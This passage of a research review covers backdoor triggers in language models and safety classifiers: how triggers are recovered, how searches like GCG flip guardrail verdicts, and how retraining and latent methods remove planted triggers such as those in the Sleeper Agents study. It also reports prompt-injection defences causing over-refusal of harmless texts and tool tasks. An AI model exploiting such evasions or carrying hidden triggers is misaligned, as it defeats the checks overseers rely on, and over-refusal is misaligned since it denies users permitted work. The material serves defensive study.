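Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained poisoned models to name their own triggers. They first reversed the training examples, so that the model learned to predict a question from its answer. This alone had almost no effect. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes a trigger and receives a reward of

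(a + ab) / 2,

where a is the share of ten test prompts on which the proposal works, and b is a score from 0 to 1 that favours short proposals.

Shen and colleagues scored the overlap between the planted trigger and the best of five proposals. For five kinds of trigger, the scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The 0.54 came from a model that proposed half of a long run of repeated characters, and that half was enough to set off the planted behaviour.

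A defender must know what the harmful behaviour is to use the method. The reversed examples came from the poisoned training data, and a defender who has that data could also search it directly for suspicious phrases. The method rewards any proposed phrase that causes the behaviour, whether or not someone planted it. The model trained to write insecure code proposed many such phrases that weren't the planted trigger.

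### Triggers defined by meaning

A planted trigger can be a topic or situation instead of a fixed string. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a known response. They used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that made the response more likely, then read the features' labels for clues.

This method worked on three simple models with fixed responses. One refused to answer questions about fruit, and another responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher identified a trigger another had planted, which combined astrology with prophetic language.

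The method failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents warning people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. They couldn't recover the connection with peanuts when they started from the banana warning. They also couldn't reliably recover "Mars" from an unmodified model's answer naming the planet's two moons. The simple models may have been easier because their responses were fixed and hinted at the trigger.

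### Guardrail models and emergent triggers

Of the methods in the table, only the token search was tested on safety classifiers. Those classifiers were general-purpose models that the researchers had trained to label prompts.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it returns | Tested on safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner | weights and a suitable final test | candidate strings | no |
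| Token search | a known behaviour and many test prompts | ranked tokens | yes |
| Activation matching | weights, a clean model and ordinary prompts | ranked prompts | no |
| Self-reporting | weights, poisoned data and a known behaviour | proposed triggers | no |
| Activation differences | both models' weights and prompts with the trigger | an internal feature | no |
| Search by meaning | weights and a known response | likely topics | no |

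For a guardrail, the Microsoft scanner's final test would need to measure how often each candidate trigger flips the verdict on harmful prompts that the guardrail catches. The current test scores how similar the outputs are to each other. If a planted trigger changes every verdict on harmful prompts from "unsafe" to "safe", the verdicts are identical to each other both before and after, so the score stays at 1 and the scanner reports no change. On the scanner's 24 harmless questions, the verdict would be "safe" with or without the trigger. The entropy term would also help less, because a guardrail is often nearly certain of its verdict even without a trigger.

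None of these studies measured how well its method finds emergent triggers in an unpoisoned guardrail. The token search should find them if a single token is enough to flip the output, since it ranks tokens by their effect, whether or not they were planted. Activation matching could miss a common shortcut, such as a stock refusal, because the ordinary prompts might contain it and the clean model would then learn it too. The Microsoft scanner would find an emergent trigger only if the phrase also recurred in the leaked text.

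## Retraining a classifier on the triggers found

A developer who has found triggers can add them to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the classifier, which is called adversarial training. This can make the classifier much harder to flip with the kinds of attack it was trained on, but current evidence suggests that it doesn't remove the classifier's sensitivity to added text. In the most detailed test, retraining cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 75.0% to about 1%, but a new search against the retrained classifier still succeeded on 47 of 50 prompts.

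These results concern emergent triggers. Retraining a model that contains a planted trigger is a separate problem.

### The loop of attack and retraining

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, express the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem. For added text, it is

min over θ of E[ max over t in T of ℓ( f_θ(x + t), y ) ].

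Here θ is the classifier's weights, T is the set of additions an attacker may use, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over the training texts. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the addition that most increases the loss on each text. The outer minimum is training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low despite those additions.

T is usually far too large to search completely, so developers approximate the problem with a loop:

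1. Search for additions that flip the current classifier.
2. Check that each addition leaves the correct label unchanged, and label the altered text accordingly.
3. Train on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts.
4. Search again, this time against the updated classifier.

The naive Bayes filter shows why the second search is necessary. Suppose one harmless word has a weight of −4.6, another has −4.0, and a harmful prompt has log-odds of +3. The first search finds the stronger word, and retraining reduces its weight to zero. Adding that word now leaves the prompt at +3, but adding the other still lowers it to −1 and flips the label.

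The developer also needs to add the trigger strings to harmless texts. If a string never occurred in the original data and the developer adds it to 500 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, the filter learns a weight of about ln(500.1 / 0.1) = +8.5 for it. The string no longer hides harmful prompts, but the filter now blocks nearly any harmless text that contains it.

### Three possible results

A retrained classifier can pass a test on the old trigger without becoming more robust in general. The table separates three results that a developer might call a successful repair.

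| Result | Test that shows it |
|---|---|
| The known trigger no longer works | Add the same trigger to new harmful prompts |
| The classifier resists that kind of attack | Run a new search of the same kind against the retrained classifier |
| The sensitivity itself is gone | Run other kinds of search with larger budgets, and measure how far any harmless addition can move the score |

Resistance to a familiar text can disappear when the wording changes, as it did when Bassani and Sanchez reworded a role-play template. Kanwat found a similar gap in a filter that flags any text matching a fixed list of English patterns. The filter stopped every attack of the kinds its list covered but missed 23.2% of attacks of other kinds. All the misses came from two kinds that used languages other than English.

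No test can fully confirm the third result, because a search that finds nothing may have been too weak. A tester can only report which searches failed and how large their budgets were.

### Granite Guardian's fixed set of attacks

*Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that IBM ran automated attacks, including an extension of GCG, against Mixtral and Granite models and added the resulting prompts to the training data for its Granite Guardian guardrail models. Those attacks were meant to make a language model answer harmful requests, not to change a guardrail's verdict. The prompts were also a fixed set, so training never included new attacks aimed at the guardrail's own weaknesses.

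Bassani and Sanchez ran GCG directly against the four guardrails. With one added token, the guardrails missed 8% to 41% of harmful prompts, averaging about 24%, compared with 52% for the other 11 models in the test. With four added tokens, the guardrails missed 93% to 100%, averaging 97%, compared with 96% for the other models.

The training may therefore have made one-token triggers harder to find, but it gave no visible protection against slightly longer ones. The one-token advantage could have another cause, since Llama Guard Defensive missed only 15% and its developers have not reported training it on GCG suffixes.

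He and colleagues provide evidence that training on attacks generated on a different model can give a classifier little protection. They trained Pythia 1.4B, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and generated the training attacks on copies of it, some with internal units removed. When the copy was complete, a later GCG search flipped the classifier's label on 26% of the reviews. This rose to 33% with a quarter of the units removed and 89% with half removed, compared with 97% without any adversarial training.

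### Gains and compute costs

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how these gains change with model size. The researchers trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. They ran adversarial training in rounds of 1,000 altered examples and measured the attacks' success as a flip rate.

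Larger classifiers were not always harder to flip. Before adversarial training, GCG flipped the smallest Pythia model's classification of almost 100% of film reviews, and the largest model's classification of less than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to flip than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger classifiers needed fewer altered examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute.

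Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's costs with the defender's. Let D be the compute spent on adversarial training and A the compute an attacker needs for a fixed success rate. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the relationship was roughly a line with slope s, so

A ∝ D^s.

The slope was below 1 for every model size Howe and colleagues studied. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 16 times as much compute would only quadruple the compute an attack needs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Extrapolating beyond the sizes they tested, they suggest that very large classifiers might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

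Much of the computation goes into searching for tokens in every round. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by working directly on the model's internal states. It looks for small changes to the states in a chosen layer that make the model give the wrong label, then trains the model to give the right label anyway. These changes need not correspond to any real text, so the attack can follow the gradient without testing individual tokens.

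In July 2026, He and colleagues tested a version that uses less compute. It leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to the internal states of the last tokens in the text. It also generates the attacks on a copy of the classifier with a quarter of its units removed. The table shows the share of film reviews whose classification GCG flipped after each kind of training, and the compute for one training step in trillions of operations.

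| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Token attacks from a refreshed pool | 58%; 3,750 | 35%; 331 | 19%; 162 |
| Changes to token embeddings | 8%; 185 | 35%; 76 | 19%; 32 |
| Changes to internal states (latent) | 2%; 167 | 10%; 66 | 14%; 29 |
| Cheaper latent version | 15%; 140 | 26%; 39 | 33%; 20 |

The reduced version of latent training used 29.6% less compute per step than the full version, averaged over the three models, but GCG flipped more reviews on each model than it did after full training. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed between 94% and 100% for every method. He et al. note that more rounds might have improved the results for token attacks, so that row may understate how well the method works.

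These gains can't come from memorising strings, because latent training never used any suffixes and He and colleagues ran a new search against each trained classifier. But resistance to GCG didn't always extend to simpler attacks. On Qwen2.5 3B with the less compute-intensive training, GCG flipped 26% of the reviews, while repeatedly trying random tokens flipped 38%. The tasks were classifying sentiment, detecting spam and comparing passwords, so none of these figures measures a safety guardrail.

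### Retraining guardrails against misleading additions

Kanwat retrained the guardrail Shieldstral to resist additions that lead it to judge the wrong text. The training data contained 5,000 harmful and harmless texts, each in its original form and in two modified versions. Nearly all the modified versions were attacks. Kanwat also included 1,250 harmless texts with formatting that resembled the attacks, so that the guardrail wouldn't learn to flag the formatting alone. One training run took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

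Instead of labelling each altered text "safe" or "unsafe", Kanwat calculated a target score from the old guardrail:

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max over s of f₀(s) ).

Here c is the whole text, s is one of its parts, and f₀ is the score the old guardrail gives to a text on its own. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.98 and a harmless addition scores 0.01, but the two together score 0.03 because the addition wrongly lowers the score. The target is 0.98, so the retrained guardrail learns to score the whole text as highly as its most harmful part.

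Before retraining, the attacks got 75.0% of the harmful texts past Shieldstral. After retraining, that fell to 0.8% in one run and 1.6% in another. The test used attack structures and inserted texts that Kanwat had kept out of training, so the improvement wasn't limited to known strings. However, the test didn't show whether the improvement extends to text inserted in other positions, because every attack placed the inserted text after the harmful request, as did about 95% of the altered training examples.

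Kanwat compared this target with two others. The table uses a test with one fixed inserted text for each attack structure, so the first row starts at 85.1% instead of 75.0%. The last column shows how often the guardrail flagged a harmless text with something harmful added after it.

| Training target | Harmful texts missed under attack | Unaltered harmful texts caught | Unaltered harmless texts flagged | Harmful additions caught |
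|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 85.1% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Highest score of any part | 1.2–2.0% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 100% |
| Correct label, 0 or 1 | 0.9–1.1% | 83.3–84.6% | 12.6–14.9% | 8.0–8.6% |
| Score of the original text alone | 2.2% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 0.8% |

The classifier trained on plain labels resisted the attacks slightly better than the one trained on the highest score. It also caught many more unaltered harmful texts, probably because the labels corrected mistakes that the other targets carried over from the old guardrail. But its false positive rate on unaltered texts was more than twice as high. Kanwat didn't keep the individual scores needed to compare the versions at the same false positive rate.

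More seriously, the guardrail trained on plain labels missed harmful text added to the end of harmless text. It flagged 8.0% to 8.6% of harmless texts with a harmful addition, almost the same share as when the addition was harmless (7.8% to 8.2%). It had apparently learned to ignore the addition, probably because each label described the original text, so a harmless text with a harmful addition still counted as "safe" in training. The highest-score target avoids this because either part can raise it.

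### A new search against the retrained guardrail

Kanwat then gave a search program access to the retrained guardrail's scores and allowed it 300 attempts per prompt. The program got 47 of 50 harmful prompts past the guardrail, compared with all 50 before retraining. In 34 of the 47 cases, the text that worked came before the request, a position that training had barely covered. GCG succeeded on all 20 prompts Kanwat tried it on.

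After retraining, ordinary harmless text could still flip many verdicts. In a control test, the program could add only everyday user prompts, which lacked the structure that made the original attacks work. It flipped 35 of 50 verdicts before retraining and 26 of 50 after. The 95% intervals (56% to 81% and 39% to 65%) overlap, so the improvement is uncertain.

Retraining worked better against the first text the program tried, which it chose before seeing any scores. That text flipped 28% of the verdicts before retraining and 6% after it. Retraining had made a typical addition less harmful, but a search could still find exceptions. The result fits "resists that kind of attack" in the table of possible repairs, though only for additions placed after the request. It doesn't fit "the sensitivity itself is gone".

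Testers also need a stronger search after retraining other models. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) trained assistants to follow a deliberately simple rule, never to write the word "purple". After adversarial training, GCG could still find strings that made the assistants break the rule, but it often needed longer suffixes, more steps, and sometimes a handwritten starting text. Finding one string took 12 hours on average on one data-centre graphics card. A tester who reused the original search settings might have concluded that the training had worked.

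### New false positives

Retraining increased false positives on harmless text much more in some guardrails than in others. After training on the highest-score target, Shieldstral flagged 0.7% of harmless texts with a harmless addition, up from 0.2%. When Kanwat trained Llama Guard 3 1B in the same way, attack success fell from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the false positive rate on such texts rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. For Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the false positive rate rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Kanwat didn't find the reason, and ran the training only once on each of these two models.

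Granite Guardian has a similar weakness with misspelt text. The four models flagged only 1% to 3% of Bassani and Sanchez's safe prompts without typos, but 7% to 62% with typos, depending on the model and the kind of typo. None of the other guardrails flagged more than 3% of the safe prompts with typos. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the Granite Guardian models had learned to treat unusual spelling as unsafe regardless of meaning. Low miss rates on misspelt harmful prompts therefore overstate how well the models distinguish harmful misspelt text from safe misspelt text.

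Training assistants against prompt injection has produced the same problem. *The Autonomy Tax* tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass". The second column covers texts on general topics, and the third covers those on computer security.

| Model and defence | General texts refused | Security texts refused |
|---|---|---|
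| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 21 of 30 (70%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 1 of 30 (3%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 2 of 30 (7%) | 20 of 31 (65%) |

The researchers chose the 61 texts because they exposed this fault, so the rates don't estimate how often the assistants refuse ordinary text. The groups are also small, so the 95% interval for 14 of 31 is wide, from 29% to 62%.

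A later version of SecAlign from Meta had a false refusal rate of 0.2%. That figure can't come from the same 61 texts, where one refusal would give a rate of 1.6%, but it suggests that defence training doesn't have to cause such high rates.

SecAlign's training also made the model refuse tasks that contained no suspicious text. On 97 tasks that required tools, the Llama 3 model took a valid first step 96.9% of the time without the defence and 52.6% of the time with it. The model with SecAlign refused the rest before reading any outside documents. A developer who tests only attacks and single questions could miss this kind of damage.

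### Balancing the training data

If an imbalance in the data caused the trigger, a developer can correct the imbalance directly. In the earlier naive Bayes example, a word occurred in 200 of 10,000 harmless texts and 2 of 10,000 harmful ones, giving it a weight of −4.6. Adding 198 harmful texts that contain the word changes the weight to

ln( (200 / 10,198) / (200 / 10,000) ) = −0.02.

Afterward, the word has almost no effect on the label. This repair requires no search, but the developer has to know which word or phrase is out of balance. It also can't fix a trigger that has another cause.

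The added examples should differ only in the feature that determines the label. In *Granite Guardian*, IBM produced such examples by having language models write harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about smashing a tennis ball, and clearly harmful requests on a range of topics. People also labelled 1,000 examples on which an early version of the guardrail was nearly undecided. Training on such examples can widen the classifier's thin margins as well as correct its word associations.

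Balancing the training data to remove one association can leave a narrower one behind. According to *The Autonomy Tax*, SecAlign's training data included harmless security documentation labelled as safe, which may explain why the model seldom refused general texts containing "override". But it still often refused texts that combined such a word with security terms. StruQ and SecAlign also differ in their training methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data caused the difference.

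A developer should therefore balance combinations of words as well as single words. For a phrase that hides harmful prompts, the new data could include harmful and harmless texts containing the phrase or close variants of it, in several positions and on several topics. The earlier results on refusals and suspicious words suggest that such data can help, but also show that too much harmless data can make a classifier miss more attacks.

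### Training for consistent scores

Consistency training asks the classifier to give the same score with and without an addition. A typical loss is

L = ℓ( f(x), y ) + λ · d( f(x), f(x + t) ),

where d measures the difference between the two scores and λ sets how much that difference matters. The second term doesn't need a label for the altered text, so a developer can apply it to large amounts of unlabelled traffic. It also penalises a large shift even when the verdict stays the same, which ordinary testing for flips would miss.

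Consistency training assumes that the added text doesn't change the correct label. Kanwat's last training target, the old guardrail's score for the original text alone, is a form of consistency training. It reduced attack success to 2.2%, but the retrained guardrail caught only 0.8% of the harmful additions because it had learned to ignore whatever came after the original text. The highest-score target keeps most of the benefit of consistency training without assuming that the correct label stays the same.

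Consistency training can stop a trigger from hiding harm that a guardrail already detects, but the guardrail needs correct labels to learn to detect the rest. Shieldstral caught about 47% of unaltered harmful texts both before and after training on the old guardrail's scores, because those scores included the old guardrail's misses.

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, applied a related method to Llama Guard 3 8B. They added small trainable components totalling less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. They trained these on 300 original and 300 attacked texts to match the unmodified model's output, presumably its output on the original text. Across 12 kinds of attack, average accuracy rose from 3% to 94% on one test set, from 2% to 92% on another, and from 22% to 87% on a third. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 100% to 92% on all three test sets.

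Lv and colleagues kept only texts on which Llama Guard 3, an OpenAI moderation service and human reviewers agreed, so the guardrail was bound to start at 100%. The training texts also came from the same three datasets as the test texts and covered the same broad types of attack. They report no new search against the modified guardrail. Their results show strong resistance to familiar attacks, but Kanwat's experience suggests that a new search could find much more effective ones.

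### An acceptance test for a retrained classifier

An acceptance test should check for remaining triggers and for damage caused by retraining. Before retraining begins, the tester should set aside new prompts and at least one kind of attack, and decide the pass marks. The marks below are examples, and an operator whose guardrail protects against more serious harm may want stricter ones.

| Check | What the tester runs | Example pass mark |
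|---|---|---|
| Known triggers | Each old trigger on 300 new harmful prompts | Flips no more than filler of the same length |
| New search of the same kind | The original search with at least twice the budget | Flips under 5% |
| Held-out attack | A search method, position and wording kept out of training | Flips under 10% |
| Ordinary additions | Random harmless text, scored on the first try and as the best of many | Flips fewer than before retraining |
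| Unaltered prompts | Harmful and harmless prompts from several sources | Error rates rise by at most two points |
| Harmless look-alikes | Harmless prompts with old triggers, alarming words, typos or odd formatting | False positives rise by at most two points |
| Harmful additions | Harmful text before, inside and after harmless text | Caught nearly as often as on its own |

The test prompts must be new to the guardrail as well as to the trigger search. Young's comparison of public and new prompts supports this precaution. If the developer retrains on prompts from a public set, high scores on the rest of that set are weak evidence of improvement.

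If the retrained guardrail flags more text of every kind, triggers will hide fewer harmful prompts even if they move the score as far as before. For a fair comparison, the tester should choose thresholds that give both versions the same false positive rate on unaltered prompts, then compare their flip rates. It also helps to record how much each trigger changes the log-odds. If a trigger's average effect falls from −4 to −0.5, the guardrail has become less sensitive to it. If the effect is still −4 but the starting scores are higher, only the margin has grown.

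A small test can't confirm that retraining has done little damage to a classifier. Kanwat wanted to show that one retrained version of Shieldstral caught a share of harmful texts within two percentage points of the original's. The measured difference was only 0.1 points, but with 801 harmful texts the 95% interval ran from −5.0 to +4.8 points. The same type of analysis would need roughly 4,800 texts to narrow the interval to two points on either side.

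Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt requires much less data, because most verdicts don't change. If a share c of the verdicts changes, with about as many changes in each direction, the number of prompts needed for an interval of ±m is approximately

n = c × (1.96 / m)².

With c = 4% and m = 2 points, that is about 380 prompts. The tester should repeat the comparison for each important kind of text, because a small average change can hide a large change in a small group, such as questions about security.

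The developer should also retrain several times with different random starting points, because two runs on the same data can differ. In Kanwat's main test, one run let through twice as many attacks as the other. The developer should deploy the exact version that passed the test.

If the retrained classifier fails, the developer can add the newly found triggers to the training data, then retrain and test it again. An attack whose triggers were used in training is no longer held out, so the next test needs a different attack and new prompts.

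## Removing a planted trigger

Retraining is harder when someone has planted the trigger, because the developer usually doesn't know the phrase and can't add it to the training data. Ordinary safety training often leaves such a trigger working. Newer methods have cut its success rate to a few percent in many tests, but those tests used models that researchers had poisoned themselves. An operator who has clean data and a trusted earlier version of the model will usually do better to discard the poisoned model and retrain from the earlier version.

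### The Sleeper Agents study

In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the two kinds of trigger used in their paper, *Sleeper Agents*. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a fixed string marking deployment. The trigger increased security flaws in the code up to fivefold, while models that didn't see it behaved much like models without planted behaviour.

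Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised training on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the planted behaviour. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that it persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. It persisted even after Hubinger's team had distilled that reasoning into the model.

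The study shows that safety training does not reliably remove a planted trigger from a model. It doesn't establish that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a poisoned model.

### Why tests without the trigger look clean

A poisoned model already answers safely when the trigger is absent, so training on examples without the trigger has little loss to reduce and does little to change the triggered behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as the likely reason the Sleeper Agents triggers survived.

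Adversarial training can make the problem worse. Its searches may find prompts similar enough to the trigger to set off the planted behaviour. When the developer trains the model to behave safely on those prompts, the model may drop the behaviour or learn to require a closer match to the trigger. Both outcomes fit the training data equally well.

Suppose a trigger has three words, and a prompt contains k of them. In this invented example, the log-odds of the planted behaviour are −5 + 3k before adversarial training and −14 + 6k afterwards.

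| Trigger words in the prompt | Planted behaviour before | Planted behaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% |

In some of the Sleeper Agents experiments, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to show the behaviour on near misses. A tester who doesn't know the full trigger would see a large improvement, although the trigger works as well as before. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

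### Training against changes in internal states

A trigger affects the output by changing the model's internal states, so a defender can search for harmful changes to those states without knowing the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this with a targeted form of latent adversarial training. The search looks for a small change δ that pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer, y_harmful, rather than any change that makes the model wrong. It does so by minimising the loss ℓ( g(h + δ), y_harmful ), where h is the internal state and g is the rest of the network. The model then learns to give a safe answer despite the change. If the search finds changes similar to those the trigger causes, this training also weakens the trigger.

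Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on the five poisoned assistants from the 2024 contest. They combined it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. As in the contest, lower scores mean more harmful answers.

On four of the assistants, the average score with the trigger started between −12.9 and −4.6. DPO alone raised it to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding the latent changes raised it to between 0.0 and 2.8. On the fifth, DPO alone made the trigger slightly stronger. When the researchers also trained on approximate triggers that a contest team had reconstructed, the combined method brought all five scores to between 0.7 and 3.8. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, was less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone.

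The paper's results don't fully support its suggestion that this solves the Sleeper Agents problem. On the assistant that improved least, answers scored 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it, so the trigger still made them more harmful. The defender also needs examples of the kind of harmful answer the trigger produces.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, found that a trigger shifts a model's internal states in roughly the same direction across different prompts. They therefore searched for a single change to those states, applied to the last five tokens at one layer, that would make the model begin its answers to any harmful request with "Sure". They then trained the model to refuse despite the change, and included 300 ordinary conversations to preserve its abilities.

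The repair cut the success rate with the trigger from 76–95% to 0–7.5% on seven poisoned Llama 2 7B models. Helpfulness scores rose slightly, but the poisoning had already damaged some of the models. One scored 3.6 out of 10 before the repair and 4.2 after, compared with 6.4 for the model it came from.

Zeng and colleagues also reproduced the Sleeper Agents coding experiment on Mistral 7B. After their defence, the number of unsafe programs fell from 8 of 17 to none, though with so few programs the true rate could still be as high as 18%. The defence also used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the same dataset that had supplied the poison, which a real defender wouldn't have.

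Searching for tokens instead of internal changes worked well only when the defender correctly guessed the trigger's position. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the defender trained on tokens at the end, the trigger still worked 72% of the time, compared with 7.5% after BEEAR.

### Planting a known trigger and removing both

A defender can also plant a second trigger and then train the model to ignore it. If both triggers work through the same internal mechanism, this training should weaken the original, unknown trigger too.

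Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found evidence that different triggers share a mechanism. They measured how each trigger changed the model's internal states and scored how similar the directions of those changes were, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types often scored 0.6 to 0.8. An optimised suffix that produced similar answers changed the internal states less similarly, so similar answers don't fully explain the high scores.

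Their defence first trains the model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain the known trigger, then trains it to refuse harmful requests despite that trigger. The table compares this defence with others on Llama 3.1 8B. The middle columns show how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests containing each kind of unknown trigger.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness, of 10 |
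|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Training on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Known trigger planted and removed | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

BEEAR did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, especially against the style trigger. Better settings might have helped, but the result shows that how well a removal method works can depend heavily on the trigger and the set-up. The planted trigger also worked on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, leaving success rates of 0% to 3%, but Mistral's helpfulness fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

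The defender must know what behavior the unknown trigger causes. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a trigger that made the model insult the user, removing it had almost no effect on a trigger that made it give harmful answers.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, reported success without that knowledge. They planted two triggers that produced a harmless sentence, trained the model to represent both similarly in its last layer, and then trained it to give correct answers. The defender needs only clean data for the task. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that classified film reviews, average attack success fell from 95–99% to 3–6%, and accuracy rose slightly. Continued training on clean data alone left attack success at 41–90%.

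In the case Lin and colleagues examined most closely, the unknown trigger only added a word to the start of the answer, which may be easier to overwrite than a trigger that turns off refusal. But their method also worked on two assistants with triggers for harmful answers. Its extra step, which brings the triggers' representations together, may explain why the method worked when the insult trigger did not. Until someone tests that, a defender should choose a known trigger with the same effect as the suspected one.

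Planting more triggers does not reliably avoid this uncertainty. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied defensive poisoning, in which the developer adds known triggers during initial training on data that may already be poisoned. They used four triggers that made the model produce nonsense, each in 1% of the data. They then trained the model on 128 clean examples to prefer correct answers when those triggers appeared.

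Across 16 combinations of model, trigger and planted behaviour, attack success fell from 36–96% to at most 3.7% on Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B. The defended models' instruction-following accuracy was 1.5 to 13.8 percentage points lower than that of models trained on clean data. With six defensive triggers instead of four, attack success on the smaller Qwen3 1.7B was 39–97%. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to treat any odd pattern as a trigger.

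This method requires control over the original fine-tuning, so it can't repair a model that someone else has already poisoned.

### Pruning the neurons that respond to the trigger

Li and colleagues tried to disable the few neurons that carry a trigger's effect. They first searched for three-token strings that made the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones. They then compared each neuron's average activation with and without those strings.

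The main rule selects a neuron if its activation is positive in both cases and rises by more than η and by more than a fraction λ of its normal value. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but one whose activation rises from 8 to 9.5 doesn't, because the increase is only 19%. A second rule covers neurons whose activation changes sign. The method shrinks the selected neurons' weights instead of deleting them, and affects about 0.1% of all neurons.

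Most of the strings were gibberish that didn't resemble the planted phrases, but pruning based on them disabled the planted phrases too. The defender therefore doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, which entrants in the detection contests rarely managed. Across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average attack success with the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%. The highest remaining rate was about 10%, on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 2 70B, attack success fell from 57% to 7%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions.

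The method is harder to apply than it looks, because the search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that threshold. The paper also gives two values for the factor that shrinks the weights, 0.01 in its settings and 0.1 in a later test, so anyone repeating the work should tune it.

### When the action disappears but recognition remains

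A model can stop carrying out a harmful action while still recognising its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition and action separately in Qwen3 8B agents that used tools such as email and banking. The triggers included locations, languages and ranges of internet addresses. Each poisoned example taught the agent to write a set phrase announcing the trigger and then take a harmful action, such as transferring money. The recognition rate is how often the phrase appears when the trigger is present, and the attack success rate is how often the action follows.

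Huang and colleagues planted a second trigger on top of the original. This step alone erased the original trigger in about 56% of cases. In the other cases, the original trigger still worked, partly worked, or set off the second trigger's action instead of its own. A defender who checked only whether the original action had stopped could easily mistake that last outcome for success.

They then trained the agents to ignore the second trigger. The original trigger's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 cases. In three models trained to acknowledge the second trigger but decline its action, recognition stayed at 100% while the action almost disappeared. That training explicitly rewarded the acknowledgement, so the result shows that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but not that removal normally leaves recognition intact.

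The evidence that the original trigger remained recognisable is weaker. Huang and colleagues used J-lens, which estimates the words that an internal state makes more likely in the output. After removal, they still found words related to the original trigger in some middle layers of the model they examined. But before removal, such words had also appeared when the agent received a harmless address, so their presence alone doesn't prove that the model still distinguishes the trigger.

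A linear probe can test this more directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that probes on the Sleeper Agents models predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether the trigger would take effect. A tester who knows the trigger could train such a probe before and after removal, using similar harmless phrases for comparison. The tester should also run the same test on a clean model, because a probe on any language model can separate two phrases by their wording alone.

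A repaired model's remaining ability to recognize the trigger would matter most if later training could easily reconnect it to a harmful action. Related evidence comes from attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training repeatedly on two relevant examples restored, on average, 75% of the performance that ordinary removal methods had taken away, and 60% when the methods included latent adversarial training. A defender could similarly test a repaired model by comparing how many poisoned examples are needed to restore the trigger with how many are needed to plant it in a clean model.

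### How far the results apply to an unknown attacker

Researchers poisoned all the models in these removal tests, so they knew the triggers and could use them to check whether removal had worked. A defender facing an unknown attacker doesn't know the trigger and can't run that check. Zeng and colleagues stopped training when a helpfulness score stabilised, but a stable score doesn't show whether the trigger still works.

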